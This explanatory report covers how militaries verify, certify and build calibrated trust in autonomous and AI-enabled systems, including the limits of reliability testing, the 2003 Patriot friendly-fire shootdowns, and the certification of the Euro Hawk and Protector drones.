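# Trusted autonomous systems: how defence programmes certify uncrewed and AI-enabled platforms and build trust in them

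## What must be shown before a military autonomous system is used

Trusted autonomous systems are machines that an armed force allows to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a human directing each step. Most are uncrewed aircraft, vessels or vehicles. "Trusted" refers to the evidence and human judgement behind that permission, and the evidence has been harder to supply. When Werner Dahm was chief scientist of the US Air Force, he told a conference that highly autonomous systems promised the service enormous gains, but that it had no way to verify and validate the most adaptable of them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

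A commander on a coast might have to decide tonight whether to launch a small uncrewed aircraft at dawn. An hour into its patrol, the aircraft will pass behind a headland and lose its radio link for forty minutes, during which nobody can see its camera picture, change its route or call it home. The commander did not build the aircraft and has never read its software. She must base her decision on test results, a certificate with conditions attached, the opinions of crews who have flown the aircraft, and a weather forecast.

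### Remote control, automation, autonomy and learning

Under remote control, a pilot on the ground flies the aircraft over a radio link and loses control if the link breaks. An automatic function follows rules fixed beforehand, so it needs no pilot from moment to moment. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, class two US Navy uncrewed aircraft as automatic: the MQ-4C, which watches the sea from high altitude, and the MQ-8 helicopter. Both fly preplanned routes under an operator's supervision and complete the programmed mission if the operator does nothing. Costello and Adams call a system autonomous when a human has delegated to it the authority to work out a new course of action in situations no plan covers. An aircraft that loses its link and flies a stored route home is therefore behaving automatically. It would be acting autonomously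 if it broke off its patrol to follow a suspicious boat and replanned the rest of its route to suit its remaining fuel.

Autonomy is separate from machine learning. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, artificial intelligence as one means of doing the task, and machine learning as one branch of artificial intelligence. An autonomous aircraft may run entirely on hand-written rules, while a remotely piloted one may carry a learned component (software whose behaviour comes from training on data) that only marks boats on the pilot's screen.

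A trained neural network usually gives the same output for the same picture, so Costello and Adams oversimplify slightly when they describe autonomous functions as typically non-deterministic, meaning that one input can lead to several outputs. Such a network is hard to test because nobody can tell from inspecting it what it will do with a new picture.

The human's role can also change during a flight. Engineers distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, a human on the loop, who watches and may intervene, and a human out of the loop, who can neither watch nor intervene. The operator of the commander's aircraft goes from on the loop to out of the loop at the headland, and returns to being on the loop forty minutes later. The Department of Defense wants testers to try a system in each of these conditions and in the transitions between them, including the case where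 the design expects a human to intervene and nobody does.

### One patrol drone and five terms

The aircraft in this example is a hypothetical fixed-wing drone with six hours' endurance, a camera, a neural network trained to recognise boats, and a route planner with hand-written rules.

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. The drone's specification might require it to turn for home once the link has been down for 45 minutes. Engineers can cut the link, first in simulation and then in flight, and time the turn. The specification might also forbid the drone ever to come within two kilometres of a neighbouring country's border. Fasano and Silva (2026) call this a negative requirement, meaning a statement of what the system must not do under any conditions. Their thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*,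 centres on undersea vehicles that work beyond reliable contact. They argue that defence programmes rarely treat such prohibitions as formal requirements, because the existing methods were developed for machines whose behaviour engineers could specify and test in full. Prohibitions are also harder to verify, because even a thousand flights that stay outside the two-kilometre limit don't prove that the next one will, whereas one timed turn is direct evidence that the drone can turn for home.

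Validation checks that the specified system does what its users need in real conditions. A drone may recognise 98 of every 100 boats in the test pictures, as its specification requires, and still be no good to crews looking for low wooden boats at dusk, because the pictures showed fibreglass launches at noon. More verification would not catch this error, because verification only checks the system against its specification, and the specification is wrong. Test and evaluation covers the trials used for both verification and validation, and the analysis of those trials.

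The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed and assured the system. For the drone, it might be daylight, wind below 15 metres a second, working satellite navigation and link gaps of up to 45 minutes. This is probably the most useful page in the commander's folder, because she can compare it with tomorrow's forecast. A 40-minute link gap is inside the envelope, but fog that delays the patrol until dusk would put the flight outside it, even though the drone itself has not changed. Envelopes are hard to define. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Manchester workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The difficulties listed there included setting complete and correct boundaries for the operating domain, and the habit of giving robots new tasks beyond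 their original safety limits.

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given environment. The main claim in the drone's assurance case might be that it will not injure anyone in the fishing village near its route while it is out of contact. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the drone keeps to a corridor over water and that it glides into the sea if the engine stops. Engineers attach evidence to each claim, such as flight logs, engine records and simulations. Evidence may also come from mathematical proofs about a neural network, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pursued in its Assured Autonomy programme, or from legal review, as with the Australian targeting aid Athena AI. Each claim also rests on assumptions about what the system can do and about its surroundings, and the workshop's participants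 wanted these stated explicitly. If the corridor claim assumes that satellite navigation works behind the headland, a reader who doubts that assumption can see that the corridor claim is in doubt too.

Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. For aircraft, the standard mostly concerns airworthiness, which is fitness to fly without unacceptable danger to the crew, other aircraft or people below. In the American military process, as Costello and Adams describe it, the authority assesses the aircraft against a list of criteria and sets operating limits, emergency procedures and warnings, and someone of the right rank accepts the remaining risk. Civil authorities cannot accept software risk in this way, so they may refuse to certify an aircraft whose software falls short of the required development standard.

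The military criteria generally assume deterministic behaviour, and the handbook that the US services share does not specifically address autonomous systems such as the drone. An airworthiness certificate would also not cover whether the drone finds boats, so the commander could hold a valid certificate for an aircraft that is safe but cannot do its job.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The commander's decision to launch also depends on her own state of mind. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a human factors review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calling trust an attitude distinguishes it from reliance, which is a behaviour. The number of launches is therefore a poor measure of trust. A commander with grave doubts about the drone may send it because she has no crewed aircraft available,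 and a crew that trusts it completely may leave it in its box because setting it up takes too long.

Trustworthiness is how far a system merits reliance for a given task. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction between trust and trustworthiness. It treats trust as a human feature that varies with experience, training and personality, so two officers who read the same test report may trust an equally trustworthy drone to very different degrees. It treats trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. It puts effective performance first among the ingredients of trustworthiness, followed by such things as safety, security, reliability, and the ability to report problems that the system cannot handle.

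Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust, also called undertrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. Lee and See, following earlier writers, call the crew's reliance misuse and the operators' rejection disuse.

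It is also not enough for a commander's trust to be right on average. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. A commander with poor resolution would trust a drone that misses five boats in ten nearly as much as one that misses one in ten. They use "functional specificity" for trust that attaches to one function rather than the whole machine, so that she might rely on the drone to get home but not to count boats at dusk. Matching trust to capability in these ways requires someone to know how trustworthy the drone is, and the test results can provide less evidence of that than their volume suggests.

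### How far testing can go

If the drone has dangerous failures at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it flies *n* hours in trials without one is e^(−*rn*). This formula follows from a simple model of software failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). In the model, a program receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability *p*. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very nearly e^(−*Ktp*), so the hourly failure rate *r* is *Kp*.

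The highest rate still plausible after a clean record, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of *r* at which e^(−*rn*) equals 0.05. This is *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run of that length would be less than 5%.

The bound falls slowly as failure-free hours accumulate. Some 32,000 hours without a failure, more than three and a half years of continuous flight by one aircraft, support only the claim that the drone fails less than about once in 10,000 hours. The drone may be far more reliable, but that many hours cannot establish it. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers would then need some 47,000 hours in total to make the same claim. For systems whose failure kills, Butler and Finelli give the customary requirement as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for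 a flight of one to ten hours. Lowering the hourly bound to one in a billion takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand drones.

Finding and fixing faults during testing improves the software much more than it improves the estimate of its failure probability. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 as six bugs were removed. They fitted a line to the improvement and extended it. On that trend, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and the 23rd would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

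Researchers disagree about how much this rules out. Bev Littlewood of City University in London takes a position close to that of NASA's Butler and Finelli, concluding in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence science laboratory, replies in effect in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that modest numbers are still worth having. He shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, concedes that it will not be practical in every case, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days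 of testing to reach the extreme levels. The exception does not apply to the drone, because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second.

The drone need not always meet the strictest figure. If it crashes into an empty sea, nobody dies, so one failure in 10,000 hours may be tolerable, and a fleet could gather the evidence for that in a season or two. The same rate would not be tolerable over the fishing village. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly urges the Pentagon to adapt its test-safety policies to uncrewed machines, whose failures endanger people in different ways from those of crewed ones. Designers can also focus the proof on a simple monitor that takes over from the complex controller before it crosses a safety limit, as the F-16's automatic ground-collision system does.

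The amount of testing needed can also be counted in situations rather than hours. A hypothetical patrol described by twenty conditions, such as wind, light, sea state, height and type of boat, each with five possible values, has 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. At one simulated patrol a second, a computer would need three million years to run them all. The Department of Defense estimates that a real system may meet billions to trillions of situations, so the hypothetical figure is high but not absurd.

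Testers run a sample of the possible combinations of conditions rather than all of them. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, names combinatorial testing as one method, which selects runs so that chosen values occur together. With twenty conditions that have five values each, about fifty runs are enough to include every pair of values at least once. Those runs would include a low sun with a white hull, but they might miss a fault that occurs only with a low sun, a white hull and a following sea.

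Testing a sample of conditions works best when a reliable model can predict what happens between them. An engineer who has measured a wing's lift at angles of attack of five and ten degrees can estimate it at seven, because physics relates the measurements. Learned components may have no comparable model, so the guidebook calls for comprehensive testing of the whole system when it includes them, even though comprehensive testing is least practical for such systems.

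### When the test hours stop counting

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trial hours are independent, the system stays unchanged, and the trial conditions represent the conditions of use. These assumptions can be hard to meet even for ordinary aircraft. For example, a hundred hours flown in the same calm week are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Learning, software updates and the presence of an enemy make the assumptions much harder to meet.

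If engineers freeze a learned component after training, the test hours are as independent as they were before. They lose that independence if the component keeps learning in service, because its behaviour in hour 500 then depends on what it encountered in the previous 499. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but it could matter a great deal when the vehicle next reaches brown ground. Such a component can also lose its competence in rare situations as it adapts to common ones. Test results then describe the system only as it was when tested. Butler and Finelli noted in a footnote that if the failure probability varies with time, testers must estimate it afresh for every moment of interest, which takes even more testing than the constant case they had already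 found infeasible.

According to the guidebook, systems that learn while in service are not yet widespread. The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, because it is the most mature area. The manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

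Routine software updates break the assumption that the system is unchanged. Strictly, 32,000 hours on version 4 are evidence only about version 4. An aircraft that gets new software every fortnight can fly at most 336 hours on any one version. Even with no failures, those hours support an upper bound of only 3/336, or about one failure in 110 hours. Engineers therefore argue that old hours carry over because, for example, the update changed how the camera stores pictures and cannot have affected navigation. They then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. The argument is reasonable for well-separated, hand-written code. It is much weaker for a neural network, where retraining can change behaviour anywhere and, according to the manual, several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models.

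Fasano and Silva propose keeping the negative requirements fixed across versions, enforcing them in a separate piece of software, and checking every update against them. The design is sensible, but it is a conceptual framework, and they report no measurements of it in use. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, argue that organisations should test a system throughout its life rather than only once.

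Trial conditions can't be assumed to represent real ones when there is an enemy. A failure rate is an average over the conditions sampled in the trials, and an enemy will look for the conditions in which the drone fails. Suppose that the drone's network misreads one kind of picture in a million. The trials would probably never reveal it. If smugglers discover which kind and paint the pattern on their decks, the network will misread nearly every boat they send, even though the drone has not changed. Jamming also lets an enemy create conditions that the trials did not cover. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation, built for a low-intensity conflict and then sent into a war where the enemy blocks the signal. On the coast, if a jammer were reported behind the headland, the dawn patrol would be outside its envelope, however many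 hours the drone had flown without failure.

More hours of the earlier kind of testing do not solve this problem. The Department of Defense manual calls for independent test data that the developers never see, with examples unlike those in the training set, and for evaluation under adversarial attack. These trials are well worth running, and they show how the drone handles the attacks that the testers thought of. They do not give a bound on the failure rate like 3/*n*, because the enemy's next attack is not a random draw from the ones already tried.

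## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system had been in service for 19 years, and had been used in one earlier war, when American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. During the invasion, nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Between 23 March and 2 April, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

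A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks an object, a computer classifies it by its flight path and other signs, and the battery can then launch an interceptor. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

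Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is more likely. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably enough for use against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. The Army changed its position because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning against the practice. The Army continued it, and also cut the training and experience of its crews.

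### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 am local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4 was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

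This account comes from the RAF board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command reached the same conclusion and found no negligence.

The battery's firing mode is less clear. The board wrote that the crew launched the missile. It also called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters. Hawley, however, traces both shootdowns to the Army's habit of switching to automatic. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described the operating protocol across the war as "largely automatic". In either mode, people were at the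 controls and had a chance to prevent the launch.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar and hurt nobody, the Associated Press reported. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him, but perhaps not whose it was.

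StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that is right, nobody was in place to veto a launch.

Allied pilots were already wary of Patriot. Aircrews released chaff, manoeuvred hard and called frantically to radar control aircraft to make Patriot radars break their lock, according to the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

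### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing.

On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist to their command centre. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks", when they followed the same aircraft. According to a press report of his account in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a reporter with the Patriot units, saw false missiles on screens and once saw a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, run into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

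In Hawley's account, the battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the ballistic missile's predicted position, and found an F/A-18C returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

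Central Command described the order differently from Hawley. In a passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators wrote that the staff had to launch quickly against what they took for a missile, and ordered the battery to launch status. That suggests a deliberate launch, whereas in Hawley's version no human decided to fire. By his account, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, a judgement he considers hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

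### Separating the causes

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado but did not rank them. One way to rank them is to ask whether correcting each one alone would have saved the aircraft.

Tighter classification criteria would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Ding reports that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it.

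The board of inquiry was certain that a working transponder on the Tornado would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. Patriot's encrypted challenge, Mode 4, was working throughout, but the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war generally, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

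Better communications might have helped. The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board considered that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Defense Science Board concluded that the problem went well beyond one battery, because Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks in the way planners tended to assume.

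Training also contributed, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats, not false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, as the crew had been taught to assume.

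The F/A-18 shootdown had different causes. Radars interfered with one another, and under the control arrangement, making the system ready also caused it to fire. A working IFF system would probably not have prevented the launch, because a ghost track has no transponder.

### Why rare enemies make alarms unreliable

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the war. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very good classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones.

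Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles. The computer detects 99% of the missiles, which gives 9.9 true alarms on average. It also mistakes 1% of the friendly aircraft for missiles, which gives 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alarms are therefore real. An operator who knows that the computer is "99% accurate" may feel nearly sure that an alarm is a missile, when the odds are about ten to one that it is a friendly aircraft.

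A human veto helps only to the extent that the operator has information the computer lacks. If she can check each alarm against independent evidence, she might reject 90% of the false alarms while wrongly rejecting 5% of the real ones. That leaves about 9.4 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft, so nearly half of the launches she allows are correct. If she has only the computer's symbol to judge by, she might reject just 10% of the false alarms. Then 90 friendly aircraft remain, and the share of correct launches barely rises, to 10%.

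Patriot did far better than this in Iraq, where nine of the 11 US engagements (82%) were correctly made against ballistic missiles. The other two, nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft. (Ding counts three friendly-fire cases in 12 engagements by including the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.) Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a trial, although the rate among aircraft that came within a battery's view must have been higher.

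### How much automation bias explains

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), in Armed Forces Journal, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People stop monitoring the machine properly and accept its output without looking for evidence against it. The reliance must be unwarranted to count as bias, so an operator who follows a computer because she has no better information is not showing it, even if the computer turns out to be wrong.

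There is good evidence that the Army encouraged over-reliance on automation. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's team to investigate because he worried about crews' lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation". The Army's own board of inquiry criticised a "blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users. Hawley's team named crews' misuse of automation as one of its two main themes. Crews were unlikely to have calibrated trust in the system, because nobody had shown them where it failed.

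It is harder to show that over-reliance decided the outcome. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked for contrary evidence by sending an IFF challenge, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the computer's classification. They had about a minute to decide and no wider air picture. A more sceptical crew might have waited, perhaps rightly, but would have risked their lives on a suspicion that nothing on the screen supported. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer trusted the automatic mode. The staff accepted a false track as real, but two batteries had reported it. In Hawley's account, the fatal error was misjudging what the system would do next, which is different from believing it too readily. Automation bias does not explain the F-16 incident, because the pilot made the mistake.

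Deference also had benefits. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Crews who hesitated more might have spared the Tornado but might also have let a missile through.

Ding argues that the decisive mistakes came long before the war. He blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which the military fixes its requirements at the start and operators try the system only near the end, when changing the design is too expensive. His clearest example is Patriot's opposite failure in 1991, when a battery did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The computer had run so long without a restart that a timing error had built up. Specialists knew of the error and had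 written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long.

Ding's argument fits the Tornado shootdown well, because people knew about both the classification problem and the weakness of IFF beforehand. It fits the ghost tracks less well, which he concedes were relatively unpredictable. He also relies heavily on Hawley's research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, Hawley's team also warned against blaming the crews, and traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

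On this evidence, design and identification faults explain more of the Tornado's loss than automation bias does. Repairing either the criteria or the transponder would have saved the aircraft, even with the same trusting crew. With neither repaired, a more sceptical crew would have helped only if they had been willing to wait while apparently under attack.

### What changed, and what a veto is worth

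The quickest change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask for permission against a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm because no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

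The British recommendations concerned the aircraft. Every crew was to check after take-off that its IFF worked, and engineers were to modify the Tornado so that any transponder failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, providing safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over Patriot.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. If a distracted or confused operator does nothing, the system holds fire, whereas in automatic mode it would launch. Weapon Safe would have saved the F/A-18 if Hawley is right that nobody meant to fire. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew would probably have consented to that engagement.

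The Army also rewrote parts of its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. Hawley's team ran a demonstration course built around deliberate practice, in which operators work through difficult cases with expert instructors. The results were positive, and units bought more training equipment afterwards, but there was little follow-up on the method, which the team considered the most important part. Army personnel rules also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

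Giving crews a veto over launches did not eliminate errors in later tests. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded from one such test that Patriot crews needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley gives no counts, and no one in these tests compared crews with and without a veto, so they cannot show how many bad launches a veto prevents.

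Boredom is part of the difficulty, and Vane described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and the less they do by hand, the longer they take to understand a failure. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. American air and missile defence had operated for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control", a forerunner of the present US rule on human judgement over the use of force. Hawley writes that nobody had defined the requirement clearly, and that it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

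Requiring a human decision for every shot does not prevent all mistaken shootdowns either. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had about four minutes to assess an approaching aircraft. Several of them reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. The ship shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Ding attributes much of the confusion to how the Aegis system displayed altitude and reassigned track numbers, which left the people making the decision with misleading information. Friendly fire has also continued since the Patriot reforms. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after its strike group had first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both crew members ejected safely. The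 War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes that loss, and a near miss with a second jet, to a combination of many problems, some of them systemic.

If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who approve each interception individually will fall behind, and some of the missiles will get through. For this reason, Hawley accepts that air defence needs an automatic mode, even though he says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

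## Euro Hawk and Protector: certifying uncrewed aircraft to fly among other air traffic

Military aircraft face a stricter procedure than the Patriot missile system, which the US Army took to Iraq in 2003 even though testers already knew it could mistake aircraft for missiles. An authority checks the aircraft's design against written requirements, and the aircraft normally stays in airspace closed to other traffic until the authority is satisfied. Germany spent more than half a billion euros on Euro Hawk, an uncrewed aircraft that never completed this process. Britain's Protector completed it in April 2025.

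Both aircraft should have been fairly easy to certify, because engineers could specify in advance how each should behave. A crew on the ground flies Protector, and Euro Hawk was closely related to the US Navy's MQ-4C, which Costello and Adams class as automatic rather than autonomous.

### From type design to certificate

The process starts with the type design, the full description of an aircraft model: its drawings, materials, software versions, manufacturing methods and limits. The authority assesses this description rather than a single aircraft, so the maker must also show that the aircraft it builds match the description. Changing a wing joint or a line of flight software changes the type design, and any evidence that depended on the old version must be reviewed again.

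The maker and the authority then agree a certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) explains that European Union aviation safety law excludes military aircraft, so each country regulates its own. The European Defence Agency publishes common criteria, which national authorities use to assemble a basis for each new aircraft from existing civil and military standards. The timing matters a great deal, because a designer who learns only after the first flight that the aircraft must survive hail can no longer simply draw a stronger wing at the outset, and has to redesign it or persuade the authority that the aircraft will never meet hail.

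The maker supplies evidence that the aircraft meets each requirement on the list, which may be a calculation, a laboratory test, a flight test or an inspection. For software, the evidence is largely a record of how engineers wrote and checked the code. The civil standard DO-178C requires a more extensive record the worse the consequences of a failure would be. For the most critical software, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and show that the tests exercised every decision in the code. The standard does not require a measured failure rate, which Butler and Finelli had shown nobody could supply.

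If the evidence satisfies the authority, it issues a type certificate for the design. In Britain, the armed service also needs a Release to Service before the aircraft can enter service. This document authorises regular flying and sets the limits for it, and the Military Aviation Authority's *General (GEN) 1000 Series Regulatory Articles* (2024) devote a separate series of rules to it. Continuing airworthiness work then lasts as long as the fleet does. Operators maintain the aircraft and report defects. If a bearing turns out to wear quickly, for example, the organisation responsible for the design has to change the inspections for every aircraft with that bearing.

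In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the Ministry of Defence's own regulator, makes the certification decision. An official in the ministry's procurement organisation holds the certificate and is responsible for the aircraft type. In Germany, the Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr, the armed forces' aviation office, now makes the decision. It opened in 2015, too late for the original Euro Hawk programme.

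Most airworthiness requirements were written for crewed aircraft. STANAG 4671, NATO's standard for large fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, is modelled on the European requirements for small crewed aeroplanes. It adds requirements for the ground control station, the data link, and the aircraft's behaviour when the link fails, and treats them all as parts of one system. A national authority still has to adopt the standard into a certification basis and decide whether a design complies. The first edition left out some major subjects, including avoiding other aircraft, releasing weapons, and any flight whose course the crew cannot predict.

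### Germany cancels Euro Hawk

Euro Hawk combined an American aircraft with a German system for intercepting radio and radar signals. Northrop Grumman built the aircraft, a version of the US Air Force's high-altitude Global Hawk. Cassidian, a subsidiary of the European aerospace company EADS, developed the sensor system, called ISIS. Germany bought one prototype and planned to buy more aircraft.

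On 13 May 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, approved a decision not to buy the series. A later Bundestag paper puts the spending at about €562 million: €261 million for the aircraft, €249 million for developing ISIS and €52 million for testing it. DefenceTalk gives a rounder figure of €600 million. According to the Bundestag paper, the minister stopped the project because of the cost of certification, which early estimates put at several hundred million euros more, possibly as much as the aircraft had cost.

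Much of the difficulty was missing documentation. Joachim Spatz led for the Free Democrats, the junior party in the government, on the parliamentary inquiry that followed. He wrote in *Euro Hawk* that the American partners either could not produce documents that German certification required or were not allowed to release them. Germany could have recreated the missing evidence only by testing and analysing the American design itself. That design was also going out of date, because the Americans kept developing Global Hawk while Germany worked on its own version. Spatz thought the failure to foresee this was the main reason costs rose. Another Bundestag paper notes that Euro Hawk derived from Block 20, a production standard that had since become obsolete. Even complete documentation for a newer Global Hawk would therefore have described a different type design.

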